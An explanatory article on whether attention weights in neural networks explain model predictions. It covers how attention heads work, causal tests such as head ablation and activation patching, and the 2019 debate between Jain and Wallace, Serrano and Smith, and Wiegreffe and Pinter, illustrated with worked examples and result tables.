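# Do attention weights explain what a model does? The debate and the causal tests of attention heads

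## Attention weights, heads and what a causal test can show

Attention moves information between the words of a text inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. For each word it processes, a transformer computes attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 and determine how much the model draws on each available word. Anyone with access to the model can plot these weights as a heatmap over the text, and people often take the words with the highest weights to be the reason for the output. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and suggested in passing that attention "could yield more interpretable models". Researchers have disputed whether it does since 2019. Some compare the weights with other measures of importance, while others change the model as it runs, for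 instance by switching off part of it, and see whether the output changes.

### How one attention head works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each position by a vector, a long list of numbers. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work on these vectors in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices, three of which turn the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ into a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$, a key $k_i = x_i W_K$ and a value vector $v_i = x_i W_V$. The queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from, and the value vectors hold that information.

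To update position $i$, the head compares its query with the key of every position $j$ that it may use. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results (a dot product), which gives a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights, by raising the constant $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

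Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that one position gets all the weight and training stalls. In a model that writes text from left to right, a position may use only itself and earlier positions. A mask enforces this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero.

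The head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight and adds them up. An output matrix $W_O$ then stretches the sum to the same length as $x_i$:

$$\text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big)\, W_O$$

In an example with invented numbers, a head processes the text "The soup burned", and the query for "burned", in the third position, is (2, 1, 0, 1). The query has four entries, so the head divides each dot product by 2, the square root of 4.

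| Token | Key | Query · key | Score | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) |
| soup | (1, 0, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.98) |
| burned | (0, 1, 2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 1) | (0.09, 0.09) |

The last column adds up to (0.16, 1.07). "The" has two thirds of the weight and would be by far the brightest word on a heatmap, but it supplies almost nothing because its value vector is tiny. Nearly everything the head passes on comes from "soup". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a general weakness of reading the weights alone. Several groups instead measure the length of the weighted vector, before or after multiplying it by the output matrix.

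Different weights can also produce the same output. Suppose four tokens have the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 give the sum (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, although their heatmaps highlight opposite halves of the text. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that such alternatives generally exist once a text has clearly more tokens than a value vector has entries. In BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions, a value vector has 64 entries. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof treats the weights as free numbers and leaves out the queries and keys that produce them. A trained head may be unable to produce the alternative weights. The proof therefore shows that a head's weights can't be worked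 out from its output, but it doesn't settle whether the model could have behaved identically with other weights.

### The residual stream and the logits

The model adds the head's output to the vector at its position rather than replacing that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total at each position the residual stream. It starts as the vector for the token itself, and every head adds its output to it. So do the feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. Because the heads in a layer make separate additions to the same total, a researcher can remove one and leave the others in its layer running. Elhage and colleagues also stress that which positions a head draws on is separable from what it moves from them. The query and key matrices determine the first,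 and the value and output matrices determine the second.

At the last position, the model multiplies the final residual stream by a matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding the same constant to all the logits leaves those probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little by itself. Researchers therefore often track the logit difference, which is the logit of one candidate answer minus the logit of another. For example, if the logit of "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in" is 2 higher than the logit of "Rome", the model gives "Paris" about 7.4 times the probability of "Rome".

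There are also practical reasons for this choice. Most effects inside the model add up in logits. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that probability, by contrast, exaggerates changes near a threshold and flattens them elsewhere. Probability can also hide a component that pushes against the correct answer, according to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023).

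### One attention step or hundreds of heads

The 2019 dispute mostly concerned older and smaller networks. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained classifiers on tasks such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. In the main version, a recurrent network reads the review word by word in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention step then gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$ and forms the weighted sum $h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. The output layer computes the label from this sum alone. Reviews in one of their datasets average 179 words, so a typical review has about 179 attention weights, shown in one heatmap.

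A decoder-only language model, which writes text one token at a time, computes many sets of attention weights. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research relies on, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For a text of 20 tokens, every head computes 210 weights, and the 144 heads together compute 30,240, so no single head's heatmap shows the whole model's attention. Information can also bypass any given head, because the residual stream carries a position's earlier content to later layers whatever the head does.

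Attention weights are harder to interpret in both designs because each weight applies to a position's vector, which already holds information from other words. In the classifiers, the recurrent network mixes in that information before attention is computed. In a transformer, the earlier attention layers do this. After the head in the example has run, the vector at "burned" contains some information from "soup", so a head in the next layer that puts all its weight on "burned" picks up information from both words. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, therefore describe attention weights as reflecting one point in the computation and leaving out the path from the input words to that point.

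Brunner and colleagues estimated how much BERT mixes information from different tokens. They calculated how strongly a small change to each input token would alter the vector at a given position, and expressed each token's influence as a share of the total. After the first layer, the original token at a position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the influence on that position's vector. The share fell to 14.4% at the sixth layer and 10.7% at the last. In the last two layers, another token had more influence than the original in about 30% of cases. A simple learned transformation could still recover the original token from the last layer's vector 93% of the time. The label under a heatmap column therefore identifies the position, but the vector there also carries information from other tokens. The first position in a decoder-only model is an exception, because it can attend only to itself.

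### What people see in the patterns

Researchers usually draw a head's attention pattern as a grid, with a row for each position that attends and a column for each position that receives attention. In a decoder-only model, the half above the main diagonal is empty. A head that attends to the previous token produces a line just below that diagonal. Attention to the first token produces a bright first column, attention to earlier copies of the same token produces scattered bright cells, and diffuse attention shades the whole lower triangle faintly.

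Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found all of these shapes, or close variants, in GPT-2 small. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token, a pattern that later researchers named the attention sink. Head 11 in layer 4 (often written 4.11, counting from zero) attends to the previous token almost regardless of the text. Other heads attend to words in repeated phrases. These include induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

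Head 4.11 also shows how easily an attention pattern can mislead. Vig and Belinkov checked which heads connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, and 4.11 scored highest of all 144, at 42%. But neighbouring words in the corpus are grammatically related 42% of the time, so a head that always attends one step back will get that score without any sensitivity to grammar. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) supports the previous-token label with an analysis of what the heads write into the model rather than where they attend. It also identifies 4.11 as a previous-token head, and heads 0.5 and 3.0 as detectors of repeated tokens.

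Head labels also depend on thresholds. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, divides the attention a head gives its target by the share it would give under uniform attention, and labels the head if the ratio is at least 30. In a context of 256 tokens, the length of Xu's test sequences, a head can reach that ratio with about 12% of its attention on the target and the other 88% elsewhere.

Most heads mix several operations, and the tidy heatmaps in papers and talks are real but selected examples. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, a mid-sized open model, while it read passages from novels. About 60% of the attention went to sinks. Of the remainder, 8.1% went to the previous token and 1.5% to an earlier copy of the current one. Oskin assigned each head's attention to a dozen such operations, and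 in the median head, the largest accounted for only 23% of non-sink attention.

Jain and Wallace argue that an attention heatmap doesn't justify the usual inference that the highlighted words are largely responsible for the model's prediction. In their example, a classifier rates a scathing film review as almost certainly negative, and the heatmap highlights the word "waste". *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) defends a more limited use of the weights.

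### Three claims, and two kinds of good explanation

Part of the disagreement comes from the fact that a heatmap can stand behind three different claims.

The importance claim is that a token with an attention weight of 0.6 mattered more to the output than a token with a weight of 0.1. This ranking can be wrong because value vectors differ in size, earlier layers mix information from different tokens, and other heads and later layers also affect the output. The claim can be tested by removing a token, or the weight on it, and checking whether the output changes more for tokens with higher weights.

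The mechanism claim is that a head's attention pattern is part of how the head works. A head that copies information from the previous position has to attend to that position. This claim can be true even when the importance claim is false. Head 4.11, for example, attends to the previous position whether or not the token there matters to the output.

The prediction claim is statistical, so accuracy on new cases is enough to support it. For example, a head might attend strongly to a person's name whenever the model is about to answer a question about that person correctly. An engineer could use this pattern to flag doubtful answers, and could check the method on new questions without altering the model. But the attention might have no effect on the answer. Perhaps earlier layers recognised the name, and this led to both the attention and the correct answer. The importance and mechanism claims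 therefore need evidence about what happens when something is changed.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately represent the process that produced the output, from plausible ones, which people find convincing whether or not they are faithful. Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful are dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the model produced the forecast.

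Researchers therefore cannot establish that an explanation is faithful by asking people to rate it or by measuring whether it helps them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, even though every heatmap misrepresents how the model works.

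Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim about relevance that researchers can test, for example by erasing the highlighted words. Such tests usually assume that the parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing. The words in "not good" plainly do not contribute independently, since "not" reverses the meaning of "good". Jacovi and Goldberg also object to all-or-nothing verdicts. They argue that any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails, and that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and range of inputs. That seems right, and it makes a single counterexample weaker evidence against a method than it first appears.

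### Three ways to intervene

Head ablation replaces a head's output and measures the change in the model's behaviour. The replacement may be zero, the head's average output over many texts, or its output on another text. The input, the learned matrices, all earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer stay the same, while every later layer recomputes its output. In Xu's experiment, a model with 51 million parameters learned to read a secret code in a text and repeat it when asked. Zeroing four first-layer heads that attended to the code cut accuracy from about 0.96 to about 0.20. Zeroing four random heads in the same layer, as a matched control, did not change accuracy. This shows that the four heads mattered, but not how much of the effect came from their attention patterns, because ablation removes the attention weights and the values together.

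A small effect from removing a head is harder to interpret than a large one. Ferrando and colleagues warn of self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for the missing head, so a head that the model regularly uses can seem unnecessary. Large effects can also mislead, because setting a head's output to zero may put later layers in a state that never occurs when the model runs normally.

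Attention knockout is a narrower test that blocks attention from one chosen position to another, in chosen layers, usually by setting the score to minus infinity as the mask does for later positions. In the first layer where the block applies, the head's value vectors and other scores stay fixed, but its other weights change because they must again add up to 1. If a researcher blocks "The" in the soup example, the weight on "soup" rises from 0.245 to 0.731, and the head's summed values go from (0.16, 1.07) to (0.27, 3.19). This roughly triples the length of that vector, even though "The" supplied almost nothing to the original sum. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), which uses the method to trace how models recall facts, also notes that information may already have passed between the two positions in an earlier layer. A knockout with no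 effect therefore does not show that the model ignored the blocked word.

Activation patching uses two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on both, saves an internal activation from one run, such as the output of a single head at a single position, and copies it into the other run. The receiving run keeps its text and everything computed before the patch, and the model recomputes everything that depends on the patched activation. Suppose the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is 3 on the first text and −3 on the second, and patching one head from the first run into the second raises the difference to 1. The patch has restored four of the six points that separate the runs. Because the copied activation comes from a real text, it is less likely to push the model into an unnatural state than setting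 the activation to zero, though the combination of two runs is still artificial.

According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, copying an activation from the intact run into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. A head can pass one test and fail the other. If two heads each supply "Paris" on their own, restoring either brings the answer back, but corrupting only one does little harm because the other still works. If the answer needs both heads, corrupting either one destroys it, and restoring only one does not bring it back.

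## Replacing and erasing attention weights in text classifiers

Researchers first tested the importance claim on text classifiers with a single attention step. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should change the prediction. They found that neither held reliably in recurrent networks. Serrano and Smith (2019) worked independently at about the same time. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, they erased weights instead of replacing them.

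### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out scores

Jain and Wallace trained models on three kinds of task. For classification, the datasets included film reviews, newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, and hospital discharge summaries. For question answering, the models had to find an answer in a news article or a short artificial story. For natural language inference, they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

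Most of the results concern a BiLSTM, a two-way recurrent network that mixes information from other words into each word's vector. For comparison, Jain and Wallace trained a simple averaging model that processes each word separately before the attention step. It classified texts about as well as the BiLSTM but was much worse at answering questions.

Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two other scores for each word. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the word's input changes slightly. They held the attention weights fixed when they calculated it, so the gradient reflects the word's effect at the weight shown in the heatmap. The leave-one-out score is the change in the output after deleting the word and running the model again.

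They compared two rankings of the same words using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated rankings score about 0. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. The table shows average correlations with the attention weights, with a range where the averages differ between classes.

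| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging model | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Anemia (discharge summaries) | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
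| CNN (questions about news) | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI 1 (questions about stories) | 8 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| SNLI (inference) | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

The correlations for the BiLSTM are mostly positive but weak. They are statistically significant for every discharge summary, largely because a 2,000-word document provides enough data to detect even a weak correlation.

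Attention agrees with the gradient much better in the averaging model than in the BiLSTM. Jain and Wallace suspect that this is because the BiLSTM mixes information from different words. But some of the agreement in the averaging model follows from its design. With attention held fixed, a word in that model can affect the output only through its own vector, which the model multiplies by the word's attention weight, so a larger weight tends to mean a larger gradient.

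Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived an exact formula for the gradient in a one-layer transformer classifier. In this formula too, every term has the attention weight as a factor. They warn that this may not hold for deeper models.

### Are gradients a fair yardstick?

Low agreement between attention weights and gradients is evidence against attention as an explanation only if gradients are a good measure of importance. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither of their measures is ground truth and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

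Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, compared attention with five newer attribution methods, which score how much each input word contributed to a prediction. One of them, LIME, deletes random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. The table gives the average Kendall's τ, excluding pairs of methods that share an algorithm. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, and its attention score combines the weights from all its layers.

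| Model | Attribution methods with one another | Attribution methods with attention |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| DistilBERT | 0.11 | 0.17 |

In DistilBERT, the attribution methods agree with one another even less than they agree with attention, so rejecting attention for failing to match them would mean rejecting most of them too. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging explanations by rank correlation unless they know the true ranking. This objection is weaker for the BiLSTM, where the attribution methods agree with one another fairly well and attention is the outlier. Jain and Wallace found the same pattern. Gradients and leave-one-out scores correlated with each other more strongly than attention did with either, by more than 0.2 on average. SNLI was the one exception, and only in the comparison with leave-one-out scores.

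Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace much of the disagreement between methods to different assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a leave-one-out score describes the effect of a deletion, so the two can rank the same words differently.

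Kendall's τ has its own weakness, because it counts every pair of words equally. Most words in a long review hardly matter, and their ranking is close to arbitrary, but they make up most of the pairs. The longer paper by Neely's group, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), includes a sentence for which nearly all the methods highlight the word "technically" and the heatmaps look much alike, yet the average τ between them is only 0.01. The paper suggests having people check whether explanations match their intuition for the case at hand, but that would test plausibility rather than faithfulness.

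*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) used Pearson correlation instead, which depends more on the words with large scores. In an LSTM that reads in one direction, attention and gradients had an average correlation of 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace found a τ of about 0.1. The models differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the disagreement concerns low-ranked words. The correlation was still only 0.19 for detecting paraphrases and 0.16 for bAbI questions that need two facts.

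Jain and Wallace anticipated the problem. They point out that noise from irrelevant words should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and the correlations in the averaging model, but both were clearly higher. Although noise probably makes the BiLSTM's figures look worse than they should, it doesn't explain why attention does worse than the alternatives.

### Shuffling the weights

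Changing the weights and watching the output avoids the need for a second measure of importance. Jain and Wallace ran the model on a text, kept the vectors for all the words, and randomly reassigned the attention weights among them 100 times. Each time, they recalculated the output and measured how far it had moved, using the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_1, \hat y_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} |\hat y_{1c} - \hat y_{2c}|$$

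Here $\hat y_{1c}$ and $\hat y_{2c}$ are the probabilities of label $c$ in the two outputs. With two labels, the distance is the change in either label's probability, so moving from 0.90 to 0.85 gives a distance of 0.05.

For the scathing review with "waste" highlighted, the median change from shuffling the weights was 0.006. Across the datasets, Jain and Wallace found many texts where one word had a large weight and shuffling still made little difference. In those cases the model would have made nearly the same prediction with the weights on other words, even though the heatmap suggests that the prediction depends on a few words.

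Mohankumar and colleagues offer an explanation. If the word vectors are nearly the same, any weighted average of them will be too. They measured this similarity with conicity, the average cosine similarity between each word's vector and the mean of all the vectors. Conicity equals 1 if all the vectors point the same way. In ordinary LSTMs it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across 14 test sets. On IMDB it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors pointing in random directions.

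They then trained LSTMs with a penalty on conicity. On IMDB, conicity fell to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Shuffling the attention weights now changed the outputs substantially. The weights also moved to different words. On Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens and received 28.6% of the ordinary LSTM's attention, but only 3.1% of the new model's. Whether the weights matter therefore depends heavily on how the rest of the network was trained, even with the same attention formula. The penalty reduced accuracy more on some tasks, such as the CNN questions, where it fell from 63.1% to 58.2%.

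### Searching for adversarial weights

Random shuffles can miss weightings that would leave the output even closer to the original. Jain and Wallace therefore also searched for adversarial attention, meaning weights that differ as much as possible from the model's own but leave the prediction nearly unchanged. To measure the difference between two sets of weights, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

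$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(\alpha_1 \,\|\, m) + \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(\alpha_2 \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \frac{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2}{2}$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(a \,\|\, b) = \sum_t a_t \ln(a_t / b_t)$. The JSD is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when no word has weight in both sets.

For each text, the search starts from the model's own weights $\hat\alpha$ and output, and looks for $k$ alternatives $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}$ that maximise

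$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \hat\alpha) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)})$$

while the TVD between each new output and the original stays within a tolerance ε. The first sum pushes the alternatives away from the original weights, and the second pushes them away from one another. Jain and Wallace set ε to 0.01 for classification. For question answering they used 0.05, because small changes to many possible answers can add up to a larger distance.

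They replaced the strict limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding ε and adjusted the alternatives step by step with Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, while keeping the word vectors and output layer fixed. They then discarded any alternative whose output was still outside the tolerance and recorded the largest remaining JSD for each text.

For many texts, this value was close to 0.69. In the scathing review, an alternative set of weights highlights "was" instead of "waste", and with either set the model gives a probability of about 0.01 that the review is positive. Such alternatives were only slightly harder to find when one word had a very high weight.

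The main exception was the task of telling from a discharge summary whether a patient had been diagnosed with diabetes. When the model predicted diabetes, the search found only weights fairly similar to the original ones, and shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot. When the model predicted no diabetes, very different weights gave much the same prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words almost always indicate the diagnosis, so the predicted probability of diabetes falls if those words lose their weight.

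### Why so many weightings give the same output

The output layer of a binary classifier multiplies the weighted sum of the word vectors by a vector θ to get one number, the logit, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability. Because this step is linear, the logit is also the weighted average of a separate score for each word:

$$L = \theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t z_t, \qquad z_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

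In an example with invented numbers, the text is "a total waste" and θ is (−3, −1).

| Word | Word vector $h_t$ | Score $z_t$ | Original weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 1) | −4 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| total | (1, 3) | −6 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| waste | (2, −1) | −5 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

The original weights give the sum (1.96, −0.88) and the alternative weights give (1.02, 1.94). Both sums produce a logit of exactly −5, which corresponds to a 0.7% probability that the review is positive. A heatmap of the original weights would show almost nothing but "waste", while a heatmap of the alternative weights would barely show it. The JSD between the two sets of weights is 0.56.

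This is so easy because the weights have to satisfy only two equations. A text with $T$ words has $T$ attention weights, which must add up to 1, and keeping the output of a binary classifier fixed adds a second constraint. That leaves $T - 2$ independent ways to change the weights, which is 1 for the three-word example and 177 for an average IMDB review of 179 words. The weights also can't become negative, which limits how far each can move, but the softmax makes every weight positive to begin with, so there is always some room.

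The proof by Brunner and colleagues is stricter because it keeps the head's entire output vector fixed, not only the final prediction. This imposes one constraint for each entry of the value vector. With 179 tokens and 64 entries, the weights can still change in at least 114 independent ways. Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output and calling the rest effective attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) notes that effective attention is no longer a probability distribution.

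The tolerance makes the adversary's job even easier. In the example, any output up to about 0.017 counts as close enough to the original 0.007. Putting all the weight on "total" would pass, and putting it all on "a" would narrowly fail, at 0.018. When a model is very confident, an ε of 0.01 can allow large changes in the logit.

The count shows only that alternative weights exist, and how different they can be depends on the scores. If every word has the same score, any weights give the same output. But if one word has a score of 10 and all the others have −2, a weight of $w$ on that word gives a logit of $12w - 2$, so the output largely determines $w$. If $w$ is 0.5, the probability is 0.982, and $w$ has to stay between about 0.46 and 0.57 to keep the output within 0.01. Redistributing the remaining weight among the other words doesn't change the output. The positive diabetes cases would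 fit this pattern if a few words have much higher scores than the rest, and the negative cases have no such words.

The adversarial search therefore shows that different heatmaps can produce the same prediction. It doesn't show that the model's actual weights had no effect. It is also weak evidence of how common the alternatives are, because the search succeeds if it finds one suitable weighting among billions. The shuffling test is better evidence of how common they are because it uses random arrangements.

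Jain and Wallace also mention that a model's attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights. *Attention is not not Explanation* pursued this objection by retraining whole models to produce different weights, and tested how well models perform with uniform weights. A prediction may also have several good explanations, with each heatmap showing one of them. Jain and Wallace would want a model to highlight all of the explanations, but accept that others may be satisfied with a single sufficient one.

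### Erasing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith used an easier test of attention. They asked only whether the weights identify the important vectors among those the attention layer receives, not whether they identify the important words in the text. The test therefore doesn't penalize attention for any mixing of information between words before that layer.

Serrano and Smith used four datasets. In three, the models sorted reviews into five or ten ratings, and in the fourth they sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics. Some of the models were hierarchical attention networks, which use one attention step to combine words into sentence vectors and a second to combine those vectors. Others had a single attention step over all the words. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention step in each model.

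To erase an item (a word or a sentence, depending on the model), they set its attention weight to zero and rescaled the other weights to add up to 1. Without the rescaling, the combined vector would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training. They then checked for a decision flip, meaning a change in the model's top label.

In hierarchical models with a recurrent encoder, erasing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one. In the exceptions, the two items tended to have similar weights. In about 8% to 12% of cases, depending on the dataset, erasing the top item flipped the decision and erasing the random one did not. The reverse happened in roughly 1% to 3%. So the weights carry some information about importance.

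However, erasing the top item left the decision unchanged in about 86% to 91% of cases, even though these models usually attend to ten or fewer sentences. Many items with weights 0.4 higher than the random item's also had almost the same effect on the output as the random item. Redundancy probably explains some of this. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, and any one of them may be enough to identify the topic. Erasing one then changes little, even if the model was using it.

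The formula for the logit suggests a further reason. If a classifier has a linear output layer, erasing item $t$ and rescaling the rest changes a label's logit by

$$L' - L = \frac{\alpha_t}{1 - \alpha_t}\,(L - z_t)$$

The effect of erasing an item depends on both its attention weight and how far its score is from the weighted average. In "a total waste", the word "waste" has a weight of 0.96 and a score of −5, which equals the average. Erasing it leaves "a" and "total" with equal weights, and the logit stays at −5.

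Lopardo and colleagues similarly point out that in their one-layer transformer, a token's attention weight doesn't matter, however large it is, if the output layer cancels the token's value vector. Attention weights are also never negative, so a heatmap of them doesn't show whether a word supports the prediction or counts against it.

### Smaller sets that change the decision

Since a decision may rest on several items together, Serrano and Smith also erased them one after another until the decision flipped. If a ranking puts the most important items at the top, it should need few erasures. Ideally, they would have compared the result with the smallest set that flips the decision, but a document with 20 sentences already has about a million possible sets. Instead they compared four rankings:

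- a random order
- the attention weights, from highest to lowest
- the gradient of the top label's probability with respect to each attention weight
- the product of that gradient and the attention weight

Erasing weights in order of attention often flipped the decision sooner than erasing them in random order, but in many cases ranking by the gradient or the product required far fewer erasures. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking gave a smaller flipping set than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking gave the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. The product often did slightly better than the gradient alone, which makes sense because the effect of an erasure depends on both the weight and the score.

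The objection about yardsticks mostly doesn't apply to this comparison, because Serrano and Smith use the gradient only to propose items to erase, not as the correct ranking. The model's output determines whether the erased set is large enough. Whenever the gradient ranking gives a smaller set, the attention ranking did not give the smallest one, even if the gradient is flawed.

Attention does better when only the top item is erased. When models without an encoder are included, erasing the item with the highest attention weight flipped the decision more often than erasing the item with the highest gradient in 14 of 24 models. The gradient's advantage comes mainly from cases that need several erasures. Erasing the top item by the product of attention weight and gradient flipped the decision more often than erasing the top item by attention in all 24.

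In models with a recurrent encoder and a single attention step over all the words, the decision often changed only after most of the words were removed, however the words were ranked. Even a perfectly faithful list of hundreds of words would hardly help a person understand the decision.

### How far the encoder reaches

Serrano and Smith suspected that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few informative words across the vectors of many others. To test this, they compared a recurrent encoder, which can carry information across the whole text, with a convolutional encoder, which combines each word only with its close neighbours. A third version had no encoder, so each vector in the attention step held information from only one word.

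Decisions flipped after far fewer erasures with the convolutional encoder than with the recurrent one, at least in models that attend directly to words. The difference was smaller in hierarchical models, probably because a document has few sentences, so a sentence's close neighbours make up much of the document. Without an encoder, the share of items that had to be erased fell sharply, and attention ranked them about as well as the gradient or better. Ranking by the product of attention and the gradient still often required fewer erasures.

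This fits Jain and Wallace's results for the averaging model, and both suggest that the encoder is a major reason why attention heatmaps mislead. In models that attend directly to words, removing a recurrent encoder lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 72.3% on Yahoo Answers and from 56.6% to 50.2% on Amazon reviews. The models without an encoder also changed their decisions more readily when Serrano and Smith erased items at random, so their faster flipping partly reflects less stable decisions.

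Neither paper tested language models. Jain and Wallace mainly studied recurrent networks with a few standard forms of attention, and left out tasks such as translation, where the output is a whole sequence. Serrano and Smith studied only the final attention layer of text classifiers, and noted that multi-head attention and earlier layers may behave differently. Decision flips are a poor measure for a model with tens of thousands of possible next tokens, because almost any change might alter the top choice.

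## Retraining the model to attend elsewhere, and what counts as explanation

Jain and Wallace's adversarial search changed the attention weights for one text at a time and left the rest of the model unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later in 2019 with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the weak correlations between attention and other importance measures convincing, but objected to the search.

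One objection to searching for alternative attention weights is that a model computes its own weights. Training adjusts the attention layer together with the encoder and the output layer, so each part comes to depend on the others. An outside search can pick weights that no trained attention layer would produce, and such weights aren't an alternative explanation of how any model works. A convincing counterexample would be a whole model that attends to other words and still makes the same predictions across a dataset.

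They also argue that a second explanation doesn't make the original one false, because people offer attention as one possible explanation, not the only one. Many weightings can give the same prediction, but the model still used a particular one. In Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples, the adversarial weights sometimes just moved to another occurrence of the same word.

The objection about trained weights is stronger than the argument about multiple explanations, and it can be tested. The argument about multiple explanations is correct but gives the importance claim little support. A heatmap accurately records the weights the model used, but if the prediction would have been the same with the weight on other words, the model used the highlighted word without needing it.

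### Does the task need attention?

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on Jain and Wallace's binary classification tasks, using the same kind of BiLSTM. They first trained models that always give every word the same weight. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform weights |
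|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.964 | 0.960 |

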